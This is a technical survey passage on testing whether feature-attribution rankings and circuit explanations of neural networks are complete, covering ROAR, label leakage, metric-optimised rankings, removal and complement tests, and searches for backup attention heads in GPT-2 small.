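Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace another ROAR error to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, which leaves strongly negative pixels in place. Part of a kite may score negatively for the label "kite" because it suggests another class even more strongly, but a new network can still learn to recognise kites from it. In their experiments, as in those of Hooker and colleagues, well-known methods scored worse on ROAR than random rankings did.

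An alternative, keep and retrain, is an addition test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and retrains the network. Refitting only the last layer of the original network, on 10% of the training data, is about 100 times faster. It also keeps the earlier layers frozen, so the refitted network stays closer to the model that the explanation describes.

In the new tests, Integrated Gradients beat two simpler gradient methods on all three small data sets. Cai and colleagues count this in the tests' favour because theory predicts it, but that reasoning is partly circular if the tests are meant to judge attribution methods. Results on larger models were less consistent. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on ResNet50 but only 3.3 on SwinT, a newer design, while a smoothed version of the method scored 30 on both. These scores summarise the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing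 the top-ranked pixels, over all the fractions tried. The last layer still trains on each method's own masks, so it could learn from the masks' shape.

### When the choice of features reveals the label

In an extreme case, a single visible feature can reveal the class whatever its value. For example, a selector could show only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and only the top-right pixel of every dog picture. A classifier trained alongside it could then predict the class from the pixel's position alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that methods which train a selector and a classifier together can learn to encode the class this way. In a completeness test, the one-pixel explanation would have perfect accuracy, and adding pixels would not change that accuracy.

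Jethani and colleagues found a subtler form of this label leakage in widely used methods. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM make a separate map for each class. If the tester requests the map for the true label, features that count against that label fall to the bottom of the ranking. The top features alone then make the true label look more likely than the full input does. In their example, a discharge note includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission given the full note is 55%. An explanation that leaves out "denies" could raise this to 80%.

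On three sets of clinical data, several such methods produced overshoot, scoring higher with some of the features than with all of them.

The first precaution is to compute the ranking without the true label, for example by explaining the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a ranking can't score higher than the full input on average if the scoring model is ideal. On individual inputs, it can still inflate the predicted class's probability by leaving out evidence against that class, so they propose rankings that try to preserve the whole distribution over classes. Those rankings rarely scored above the full input, and when they did, the margin was smaller than for the class-based rankings.

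#### Scoring with a surrogate

The second precaution concerns the model that does the scoring. Jethani and colleagues train one surrogate model on inputs with randomly chosen features masked, and use it to score every ranking. For an input x and a random mask s, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\; \text{KL}\big(\,p(y \mid x)\;\|\;p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x \text{ masked by } s)\,\big)$$

where p(y | x) is the distribution of the label given the full input. Missing features are no longer unfamiliar to the surrogate. Random masks also have no connection to the class, so the surrogate can't learn to read a label from the position of a gap, as a network retrained on one method's masks can. And it needs training only once.

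But the surrogate is also a new model, trained to predict the label as well as the visible features allow. Its curve therefore reflects the information in the data, and it has the same drawback as ROAR in the two-watermark example. To stay closer to the original model, a tester can train the surrogate to reproduce that model's outputs instead of the labels. In either case, the surrogate should match the original on full inputs, and Jethani and colleagues checked this.

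Using a surrogate also can't prevent a ranking from selecting misleading features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested EVAL-X, a pair of measures that use a model trained with random masks and are meant to expose explanations that encode a label. The experimenters encoded predictions by choosing words typical of the label they wanted to convey. On film reviews, the evaluator recovered the label from ten such words with 83.7% accuracy, too high for the measure to flag them. Training with random masks didn't prevent this because the evaluator predicted the label from the words themselves.

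### Rankings optimised for the test

A ranking can also do well because a search optimised it for the test. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) used beam search to rank the words in a sentiment classifier's inputs, maximising the removal score minus the addition gap. The removal score is the fall in the predicted class's probability as words are removed in order of rank, averaged over all steps. The addition gap is the average shortfall from the prediction on the full text as words are restored in order of rank, so lower is better.

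| Ranking | Removal score | Addition gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |

The search was also fast. With the narrowest beam, it took 0.38 seconds per sentence and still beat LIME, which took 4.75. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts the score as the measure of quality would use a method that doesn't optimise it.

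In the AND model, a search using only the removal score would choose an order whose top two inputs do nothing by themselves. Removing the inputs in the order x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ gives falls of 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 3.7. The order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, which keeps the pairs together, gives 0.7, 0.7, 1 and 1, a total of only 3.4. Including the addition gap corrects this, because the gaps total 3.3 for the first order and 2.6 for the second.

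Zhou and Shah checked whether their search had merely exploited the score. Its rankings were competitive on most other removal measures, and they stayed ahead after random changes to the order. In a more revealing test, they gave the sentences random labels, inserted text that predicted the new labels, and retrained the classifier. When the inserted text was a single word, the search, LIME and a method that removes one word at a time all ranked it first. When each class had its own inserted sentences, the search placed 67% of the inserted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for plain gradients.

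Plain gradients had the worst removal score of any real method, yet in this test they did slightly better than the ranking optimised for that score. This result is tentative because a classifier may recognise the inserted phrase "A total waste of time" by the word "waste" alone. Still, the mismatch is evidence against evaluating a ranking only by its removal score.

A high score is even weaker evidence when the ranking came from a search for high scores, because it mostly shows that the search worked. Testing on new inputs doesn't help, because each map applies to a single image or sentence. The tester needs a check that the search could not use, such as a different replacement for the hidden words or a model with planted evidence. Zhou and Shah liken planted evidence to the correct labels used to test a classifier, which are not available to the classifier when it makes its predictions.

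Sometimes no single ranking gives the best set of features at every size, even with a perfect search. Jethani and colleagues describe an example with three features. Together, x₁ and x₂ predict the answer perfectly but are weak predictors separately, while x₃ alone is almost perfect. The best single feature is therefore x₃ and the best pair is x₁ and x₂, but the top two features of any ranking must include its top one. If the ranking starts with x₃, performance still rises slightly when the last feature is added, so an explanation that keeps the top two looks incomplete even though x₁ and x₂ would have been enough.

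## Redundant units: why a flat curve can mislead

Restoring a unit doesn't change the score when another unit already makes the same contribution, so the addition test can't distinguish a redundant unit from one the model never uses. In the six-unit toy model, having A, B or both adds 4 to the score, C and D together add 3, E adds 2 and N subtracts 1. An explanation that keeps A, C, D, E and N scores 8, the same as the whole model, and restoring B leaves the score at 8. The curve is flat after the cut-off, so the explanation passes even though it omits a unit that can supply half of the model's score.

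Switching off A shows that the kept set is missing B. The kept set's performance falls to 4 because none of its remaining units can replace A, while the whole model, which still has B, stays at 8. The addition test showed no difference, but the removal test shows a difference of 4.

### The removal test

To run a removal test, pick a group K of units from the kept set S, switch them off in both S and the whole model M, and compare what is left:

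$$\text{incompleteness score}(K) = \left| F(S \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

If K is empty, the score is the ordinary gap between the kept set and the whole model. The kept set counts as complete if the score is small for every K. In the toy example, the five kept units form 32 groups. The score is 4 for the 16 groups that include A and 0 for the other 16.

Some omissions can be detected only by removing several units at once. If the kept set also held an exact copy of A, removing either one would leave the other working, and only removing both would reveal that B is missing. With m copies in the kept set, only one in 2ᵐ of the possible groups to remove contains them all. The more copies an explanation already includes, the harder it is to detect that one is missing.

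Errors can also cancel for a particular K. Suppose N contributes −4 to the score and the explanation omits both B and N. The kept set scores 9 and the whole model scores 5, but with A removed they both score 5. A tester who tried only K = {A} would see no gap.

### Backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed the removal test after an unexpected result in their work on GPT-2 small. By their account, the model picks "Mary" in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S is the repeated name) use this to steer later heads away from "John". Three name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to into the prediction. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

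Most of these jobs were shared by several heads, so the researchers suspected that they had missed some heads that did the same work. They switched off all three name movers at once, which should have ruined performance on the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because heads that had done little before were now copying the name.

They added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit, choosing those with a direct effect above 2% after the removal, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John".

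The backups don't account for all of the recovery. The intact model also has two negative heads, which lower the correct name's score. After the name movers were removed, these heads lowered it less, and one began to raise it. A tester who looks only for spare copies would miss this part of the compensation.

Wang and colleagues guess that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work without them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear why or how the compensation happens.

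The finished circuit has 26 heads, including the eight backups. It keeps 87% of the whole model's logit difference (about 3.10 out of 3.56) when everything else is replaced by averages.

### Choosing which units to remove

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each needs two measurements, one on the circuit and one on the whole model. At one second per measurement, checking them all would take about four years, and every extra head would double the time. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They did the same for a naive circuit of 13 heads, which includes the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and most of the heads that detect repetition, but no backup or negative heads.

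| How to choose K | 26-head circuit | 13-head naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random groups | small gaps | whole model far ahead of the circuit |
| All heads with the same job | small gaps | whole model far ahead of the circuit |
| Greedy search | gaps of up to 3.09 | similarly large gaps |

Random groups are a weak test for a circuit of this size. Each removes about 13 of the 26 heads, which probably does so much damage that the circuit and the whole model both score badly, with little gap between them. Random groups can also easily miss small sets of heads that have a specific effect. If a gap appears only when five particular heads are all off, the chance that at least one of ten random groups includes all five is about 27%.

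Removing a whole class of heads is a more targeted test, because heads that do the same job are the most likely to have a missing copy. But it depends on the researchers grouping the heads correctly, and it can't find redundancy between heads in different groups.

Wang and colleagues describe all the gaps from these two methods as small for the 26-head circuit but, judging by their other figures, one may not be. An appendix lists the circuit's logit difference without the three name movers as 2.11. If the whole model keeps 95% of its logit difference of 3.56 after the same removal, it scores 3.38, and the gap is about 1.3. However, the same appendix implies that the intact circuit scores 2.62, not 3.10, so the two sets of figures may come from different set-ups, and the real gap could be smaller.

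#### The greedy search

The greedy search builds up K one head at a time:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw ten heads at random from those still in the circuit (five for the naive circuit).
3. Add to K the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues ran this ten times and kept the groups with the largest incompleteness scores, including groups from partway through a run. The worst gap, 3.09, is 87% of the whole model's logit difference. (That this matches the share the circuit keeps is a coincidence.)

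According to the main text, the search maximises the incompleteness score, but the rule printed in the appendix uses only the circuit's score, not the whole model's. The rule happens to work on the toy model because removing A changes the kept set's score more than removing anything else. If E gave 5 instead of 2, the rule would remove E first, which would lower the scores of the kept set and the whole model equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Maximising the gap directly would avoid this, but it would also require running the damaged whole model for each candidate. The printed search may therefore have missed groups with a higher incompleteness score than the one it found.

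The four groups listed in the appendix have four to seven heads each, drawn from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't work out from them what the circuit lacks. But every group contains at least one previous-token head, which attends to the word just before, and at least one induction head, which uses that information to recognise a repeated word. This may be because the whole model has other ways to detect that "John" appears twice, or because the search rule favours heads that the circuit relies on heavily.

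#### Two circuits with the same worst case

The naive circuit looks better than the 26-head circuit when each is compared with the undamaged model. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the undamaged model's, while the larger circuit's is 0.46 away. Leaving out the negative heads probably raises the naive circuit's logit difference and makes up for the helpful heads it lacks. In the appendix, removing the two negative heads from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, above the undamaged model's.

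Removing random groups or whole classes correctly showed that the naive circuit is less complete, but the greedy search gave both circuits similarly bad results. One explanation is a ceiling on the gap between the circuit and the whole model. If the damaged circuit drops to zero while the whole model loses nothing, the gap is 3.56, and it can go higher only if the damage improves the whole model or pushes the circuit below zero. The worst case can't rank two circuits that both come close to this ceiling, however different they are otherwise.

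A greedy search can therefore refute a claim of completeness, but it's a poor way to measure how incomplete a circuit is. Every circuit much smaller than its model may even fail for some K, and then we would learn little from any particular circuit's failure. The largest of many noisy measurements also tends to be an overestimate, so the worst group needs measuring again on fresh prompts.

Reporting the worst gap for each size of K would be more informative. A circuit that fails after one removal has a more serious omission than one that fails only after six. Twenty-six heads form 2,951 groups of one, two or three, few enough to test them all. The tester could then say that the circuit is complete for up to three removals, within a stated tolerance. For the naive circuit, one of the groups of three would be the name movers, and removing them would reveal the missing backups.

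### AND, OR and additive structure

Whether a test detects a missing unit depends on how that unit combines with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the connections into a part of the model as three kinds of gate. AND and OR gates work as in the earlier toy models, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

They build each gate in a tiny network with two attention heads and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each head sends a signal of 1, and x is the total that arrives:

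- ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate. It outputs 1 if both signals arrive and 0 otherwise.
- 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate. It outputs 1 if either signal arrives or both do.
- ReLU(x) is an ADDER gate. With one of the signals raised to 1.5, it outputs 2.5 for both and 1 or 1.5 for one.

Now switch a single connection, either off in the intact network or on in a network where everything is off:

| Gate | Remove one | Restore one | Which search misses it |
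|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 falls to 0 | stays at 0 | restoring one at a time |
| OR | stays at 1 | 0 rises to 1 | removing one at a time |
| ADDER | 2.5 falls to 1.5 or 1 | 0 rises to 1 or 1.5 | neither |

Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for finding circuits work by removing connections, so the connections they miss are mostly those of OR gates. ACDC makes each removal permanent. It drops connections of an OR gate as long as nothing changes, which leaves one connection per gate, and the order of the search determines which one. Gradient methods score each connection with all the others intact, so they give every connection of the gate a score near zero and find none. In an attribution ranking, those connections end up far below the cut-off.

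#### Combining removal and restoration

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to run the same method both ways and combine the results. On the toy model, adding the two scores for each unit gives:

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the whole model | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Restored alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

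Every useful unit now has a clearly positive score. E looks as important as A only because additive units count twice. The method takes roughly twice as much computation as one search, far less than testing combinations.

Chen and colleagues also label each connection by which search finds it: AND if only removal does, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. In the Mary-and-John task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, while the OR gates joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This fits the redundancy that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. If one search finds a much larger circuit than the other, the larger circuit will contain additive connections that the smaller one lacks, and these will get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of connections.

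They compared the combined method with removal alone on GPT-2 small, using three tasks, three discovery methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting a circuit found by the combined method reduced performance more than deleting one found by removal alone, so less of the behaviour had survived outside the circuit. The difference was largest for the gradient method, as expected from the analysis of OR gates. Circuits from the combined method matched the whole model about as well as those from removal alone, and better than those from restoration alone.

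The combined method also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues made 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. On the Mary-and-John task with 1,000 connections, using both searches reduced the average disagreement by 22 connections for ACDC, 5 for the gradient method and 90 for EdgePruning, which trains a mask to select the connections to keep.

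Consistency is weaker evidence of completeness than the deletion results, because a method that always returned the same incomplete circuit would be perfectly consistent. For EdgePruning, the combined method also averages two separately trained masks, and averaging reduces random variation whether or not it recovers any OR gates. The published figures show only how much disagreement fell, not how much remained.

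Both searches can miss important units when gates are nested. Suppose a model outputs 1 if G and H are both on, or if I and J are both on. Removing any one unit doesn't change the output, because the other pair is still on. Restoring any one unit when all four are off doesn't change it either, because that unit's partner is still off. Each unit therefore scores zero in both directions, and its two scores sum to zero. Chen and colleagues limit their analysis to gates that connect directly to the output, because gates in between make the effects hard to separate. Real models have many layers, so the guarantee may often not apply.

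### Removing the whole kept set

The complement test removes the entire kept set from the model and measures how well the remaining units perform. It's the removal test with K equal to S, and it needs only one new measurement. Removing A, C, D, E and N from the toy model leaves B, which still scores 4, so the test detects the omission that the addition test missed.

Chen and colleagues use this test as their measure of completeness. They cite earlier researchers who recommended it because a small sample of groups K can give an unreliable estimate. But it tests only necessity. According to their analysis, a circuit can get the best possible result on the complement test with only one connection from each AND gate. In the toy example, an explanation that keeps everything but D passes because its complement, D alone, scores 0. The addition test catches this case because restoring D raises the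 score from 5 to 8.

The two tests together can still miss backups that depend on something in the kept set. The naive Mary-and-John circuit contains all the S-inhibition heads, and Chen and colleagues' map of the task shows that these heads also feed a backup name mover. Removing the whole circuit removes the signal that keeps the backups from copying the wrong name, so they would probably fail too, and the complement would score low. The naive circuit also nearly matches the whole model when run alone, so it would probably pass both checks while lacking all eight backups. Removing the name movers while leaving the S-inhibition heads in place exposes the backups.

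Results in *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) suggest that the complement test is also too easy to pass. The paper looks for the connections that a model uses to answer a single prompt. Its best method makes several candidate circuits from paraphrases of the prompt and keeps the one that matches the model most closely. On multiple-choice exam questions, this method reached an average score of about 0.6 out of 1 with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of those in the model, while a standard gradient method needed about 200,000 to do as well. Yet the complements scored uniformly low, whichever method had chosen the circuit.

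On the multiple-choice questions, the complements scored around 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as circuits made of random connections. Wu and Barez reasonably take the low scores as evidence that their circuits are necessary. But deleting many connections may be enough to disrupt the model even if the deleted set is a poor explanation, and a test that gives good and bad circuits the same result can't help anyone choose between them.

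Their score is 1 when a circuit performs exactly as well as the whole model, and it falls towards 0 as the circuit performs increasingly better or worse. A complement that performs much better than the whole model therefore gets 0, just like one that has lost the behaviour completely. Raw performance is safer for a complement test, because the aim is to find out whether any of the behaviour survives.

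### Do backup units belong in the explanation?

The removal test counts an explanation as incomplete if it omits a unit that acts only after the model is damaged. Whether that is fair depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover, which researchers disagree about.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) uses a strict definition of completeness, under which a circuit must contain every parameter relevant to a behaviour. A parameter is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one damaged version of the model. In the toy model, B is relevant because switching it off affects the behaviour once A is gone, even though doing so has no effect in the intact model. The eight backup name movers are relevant for the same reason.

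One argument for the strict view is that people use explanations to intervene on models. Disabling the three name movers to stop the model copying the name would leave that behaviour almost unchanged.

Backup heads may also have a normal role on other inputs. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on random sequences of tokens repeated twice, and most of the backup heads seemed to help predict the next token even in the intact model. An explanation that leaves out a head because it is only a backup on one set of sentences may therefore fail when the inputs change, since that head can play a main role on others.

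The argument against including the backup heads is that the name movers are always present in the intact model. An explanation of how the model answers normal prompts should describe what happens on those prompts, and the backups contribute very little on the Mary-and-John sentences. Removing heads also changes how the others behave, as the negative heads showed, so the result of a removal test partly reflects the damaged model.

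Including backups also makes explanations longer, often with little benefit. Two of the eight backup heads change the circuit's logit difference by only 0.04 each, even in the test that Wang and colleagues chose to show that these heads matter.

Chang and Bergen don't hold their own circuits to the strict standard. They looked for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. In a model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters were enough to track such predictions closely (a correlation of 0.96). Deleting these parameters badly damaged the model, while deleting the same number of random ones had almost no effect. The set is sufficient for these simple predictions, and the model needs it to predict text well. But Chang and Bergen say the set may not be complete, because other parameters might be able to make the same predictions. One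 working set is enough for their purpose, which is to give researchers a small, well-understood base to which they can add other circuits.

They also note that checking every damaged version of a model is usually impossible, which is a practical reason to settle for necessity and sufficiency. The strict definition also sets no minimum size for an effect and no limit on the damage. Taken literally, it might count only the whole model as a complete explanation, because in a large network almost any parameter will shift the output slightly in some badly damaged version. To be usable, the definition needs a tolerance for small effects and a limit on how many units the tester may remove.

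The strict view is most convincing for units like B, which always perform their function but add nothing while a copy is also on. Wang and colleagues introduce completeness with such a case, in which two identical circuits run side by side and the model uses both. The view is less convincing for a head that stays nearly inactive until another head fails. Both kinds of unit produce the same flat curve and the same gap in a removal test, so telling them apart requires looking at what the unit does in the intact model.

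An explanation can accommodate both views by giving two lists. One list would contain the units that produce the behaviour in the intact model, and the other would contain the units that take over after a removal, each listed under the removal that causes it to do so. For GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads would go in the second list under "after the loss of the three name movers".

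## Finding the units the ranking missed

When a completeness test fails, the tester still has to find the missing units. If the addition test failed, the search can start at the rank where the curve jumps. If only the removal test failed, the tester knows which group K revealed that the ranking was incomplete, but not which units outside the kept set compensated when K was removed.

Finding the missed units by continuing down the original ranking may take a long time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task by how much the logit difference falls when each head alone is replaced. The four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 15 and 128. A tester who restored heads in that order would go through almost nine-tenths of them before reaching the last of these four.

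Ranking the heads by restoring each one alone raises the same four to ranks 4–12, but it ranks other heads in the circuit lower. The removal ranking has all nine heads that help detect a repeated name in its top 26, while the restoration ranking has only one of them there.

### Ranking by growth after removal

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a search for backup units. The search needs a set of primary units, P, whose failure the backups are supposed to compensate for. After a failed removal test, the natural choice for P is the group K that exposed the gap.

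1. Remove each candidate by itself from the intact model, and record the size of the change in the output.
2. Remove all of P together, and record the new output.
3. With P still off, remove each candidate in turn, and record the size of the change from step 2.
4. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

Write e(u) for the size of the change when unit u is removed from the intact model, and e(u | P) for the size when P is already off. The score is

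$$\text{growth}(u) = e(u \mid P) - e(u)$$

In the six-unit toy model, A is the primary unit and the score F is the output. F is 8 whether the model is intact or missing A, because B compensates for the loss of A.

| Candidate | B | C | D | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when removed, A on | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Change when removed, A off | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Growth | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

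Only B becomes more important. C, D and E matter equally with and without A, so the subtraction removes them from the list.

The search also works for the nested gates, where removal and restoration both failed. The model outputs 1 if G and H are both on, or if I and J are both on. If G is the primary unit, turning it off makes the output depend entirely on I and J, so each has a growth of 1.

For language models, Gong and colleagues measure the change over the whole vocabulary, so the search doesn't need to know the right answer. If removing a unit changes the logit of word i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that word probability pᵢ, the size is

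$$e = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over the prompts. Subtracting the mean removes any shift that all the logits share, since such a shift leaves the predictions unchanged.

Because growth is measured in squared effects, the search can rank a small change in an already strong unit above a larger change in a dormant one. For example, a dormant unit whose effect goes from 0 to 0.4 has a growth of 0.16, while a strong unit whose effect goes from 1.0 to 1.1 has a growth of 0.21.

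### What the intact model can't reveal

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups look exactly like idle units until the primary units are gone. Let q be 1 while the primary units are on and 0 when they are off. The model contains a backup b and an idle unit n, both active at 1, and its output is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Removing either b or n changes nothing, the gradient with respect to each is zero, and their activations are equal. Any score that uses only a unit's removal effect, gradient and activation must give b and n the same value. When q is 0, the output equals b, so removing b reduces the output to zero, while removing n still has no effect.

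The proof does not rule out every way of ranking units. Restoring b alone, with everything else off, raises the output from 0 to 1, so a restoration ranking would separate the two units. A score can also compare a unit with the primary units without removing anything. Co-activation, for example, ranks heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the primary heads across prompts, and it does very well on the Mary-and-John backups.

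### Recovering the eight known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the search on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as P and the other 141 heads as candidates. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking | What it uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
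| Single removal | intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* GradDrop, a gradient method | intact model | 0.665 |
| Conditional energy, e(u \| P) | model without P | 0.758 |
| Co-activation | similarity to P in the intact model | 0.93 |
| AtP* GradDrop, difference | both states | 0.938 |
| Growth | both states | 0.941 |
| Ratio e(u \| P) / e(u) | both states | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since the same comparison raises the gradient method from 0.665 to 0.938. The ratio does best, probably because it doesn't favour units that were already strong. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference, partly because dividing by an effect near zero is unstable.

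Although the ranking has an AUC of 0.941, only four of its first eight heads are documented backups, and six of the eight documented backups appear in its first 20. All eight are in the last three of the model's twelve layers, so a ranking could score well just by placing late heads first. Within those three layers the AUC is still 0.909, which mostly rules out that explanation.

The AUC depends heavily on the choice of P. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the change in output and their depth. Using these trios as P gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the AUC to 0.74, while using only one of the three name movers left it at 0.94. A short list of well-supported primary units is therefore a better choice for P than a long speculative one.

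### Closing the gap is a different goal

Recovering known backups isn't the same as making the explanation complete. Gong and colleagues also added the first eight heads of each ranking to a circuit that lacked the backups, and checked whether the circuit then responded to the loss of the name movers as the whole model does. Their incompleteness measure compares two falls in the logit difference:

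$$D = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus P)] - [F(S) - F(S \setminus P)]\,\big|$$

In a second test, they removed the name movers together with each group of eight, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the name movers and the documented backups. The last column gives the average distance between the two.

| Eight heads from | Known backups among them | Incompleteness D | Distance |
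|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | – | 0.474 | – |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.499 | 1.24 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 0.403 | 1.79 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0 | 0.309 | 2.70 |
| Growth | 4 | 0.236 | 0.99 |
| Conditional energy | 1 | 0.181 | 1.71 |
| Documented circuit | 8 | 0.300 | 0 |

The growth ranking halves the gap, from 0.47 to 0.236. But conditional energy reduces it to 0.181 while finding only one known backup, and the gradient method, which finds none, does about as well as the documented circuit. The difference between 0.236 and 0.181 is modest for averages over four sets of prompts, with standard deviations of 0.037 and 0.027. Even so, there is no sign that the best method for finding backups is also the best for closing the gap.

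A circuit can respond wrongly to a removal for reasons other than a missing backup. Conditional energy selects any unit that has a large effect once the name movers are off, including units that already had one before. A complete explanation should include these units, but identifying what takes over after a failure requires the growth ranking or the ratio, and then evidence about what each unit does.

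D is also a narrow measure of completeness because it covers only one removed group and ignores any error that is the same before and after the removal. If the toy explanation left out E instead of B, it would score 6 both with and without A, while the whole model scores 8 both times. D would be 0, although the explanation is wrong by 2 in both cases. The incompleteness score used for the removal test would be 2.

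The growth ranking's average error of 0.99 in matching the documented backups is large, because removing the name movers and all eight backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30 in total. Random heads have an error of 1.24. Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranking's result as a close match. The match is better on the full distribution of predictions, where the KL divergence is 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

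### Eight other models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so the evidence from other models is indirect. Gong and colleagues tested eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeating a random sequence of tokens. They used the four strongest induction heads as P, then selected ten more heads with each ranking. They scored each ranking by dividing the damage from removing P and its ten heads by the damage from removing P and ten random heads.

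The heads chosen by the growth ranking did more damage than random heads in all eight models, with ratios from 1.9 to 22.5. The growth ranking's ratio averaged 6.70 over model families, compared with 6.86 for AtP* GradDrop, 4.20 for single removal and 2.63 for co-activation. It beat AtP* GradDrop in five of the eight models and single removal in five.

Gong and colleagues call this circuit completion, but they removed the chosen heads and never added them to a circuit. Greater damage is also weak evidence of a backup, because removing unrelated components can hurt performance too, as they warn in their analysis of GPT-2 small. In that model, the gradient method did the most damage without choosing any known backups. The results on the eight models show that the growth ranking finds heads that matter after the loss of P, but a gradient score on the intact model does this about as well.

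A more direct check used GPT-2 small with four kinds of primary head. After removing P, the researchers held one head at a time at its original output, so it couldn't respond to the removal, and measured how much further performance fell. The growth scores agreed with these results in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

### Dormant units and counterweights

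The word "backup" suggests a unit that is inactive until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such units were working against the primary unit all along. Let λ be the strength of the primary unit's signal about the answer, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. They find that the contribution of a later unit r is close to a straight line:

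$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If own is 1 and γ is −1, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although its response to the signal has not changed. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

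Measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account. They turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much performance fell, on average, when they removed a documented backup head. The drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This doesn't settle the question for any single head, because the average covers eight heads, and some of them could switch on abruptly at different levels.

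If the account is right, a counterweight acts in the intact model, so it belongs in an explanation's main list rather than in a separate list of units that take over after a failure. How much it grows also depends on the replacement, because zeros, averages and resampling leave different amounts of signal in place. The order seems more stable than the sizes. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with four replacements, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974.

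Some backups' effects may not grow at all when the units they back up are turned off. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, three of the four backups that behave like name movers had about the same effect on the logit difference whether or not the name movers were on, so ranking by growth on that measure would not find them. Another backup lowered the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers were on and raised it by 0.24 when they were off. A search that ignores the sign would count this change from hindering the model to helping it as a decline.

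### Holding later units still

*Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, instead prevents compensation, using an idea from philosophical work on causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and broken it. But in fact Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as the cause.

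In a language model, the tester replaces one or more units while holding some later units, called witnesses, at their values on the original prompt. In the model with output q + (1 − q)b, the backup contributes 0 while the primary units are on. If the tester holds that contribution at 0 and then removes the primary units, the output falls from 1 to 0. Without the witness, it would stay at 1.

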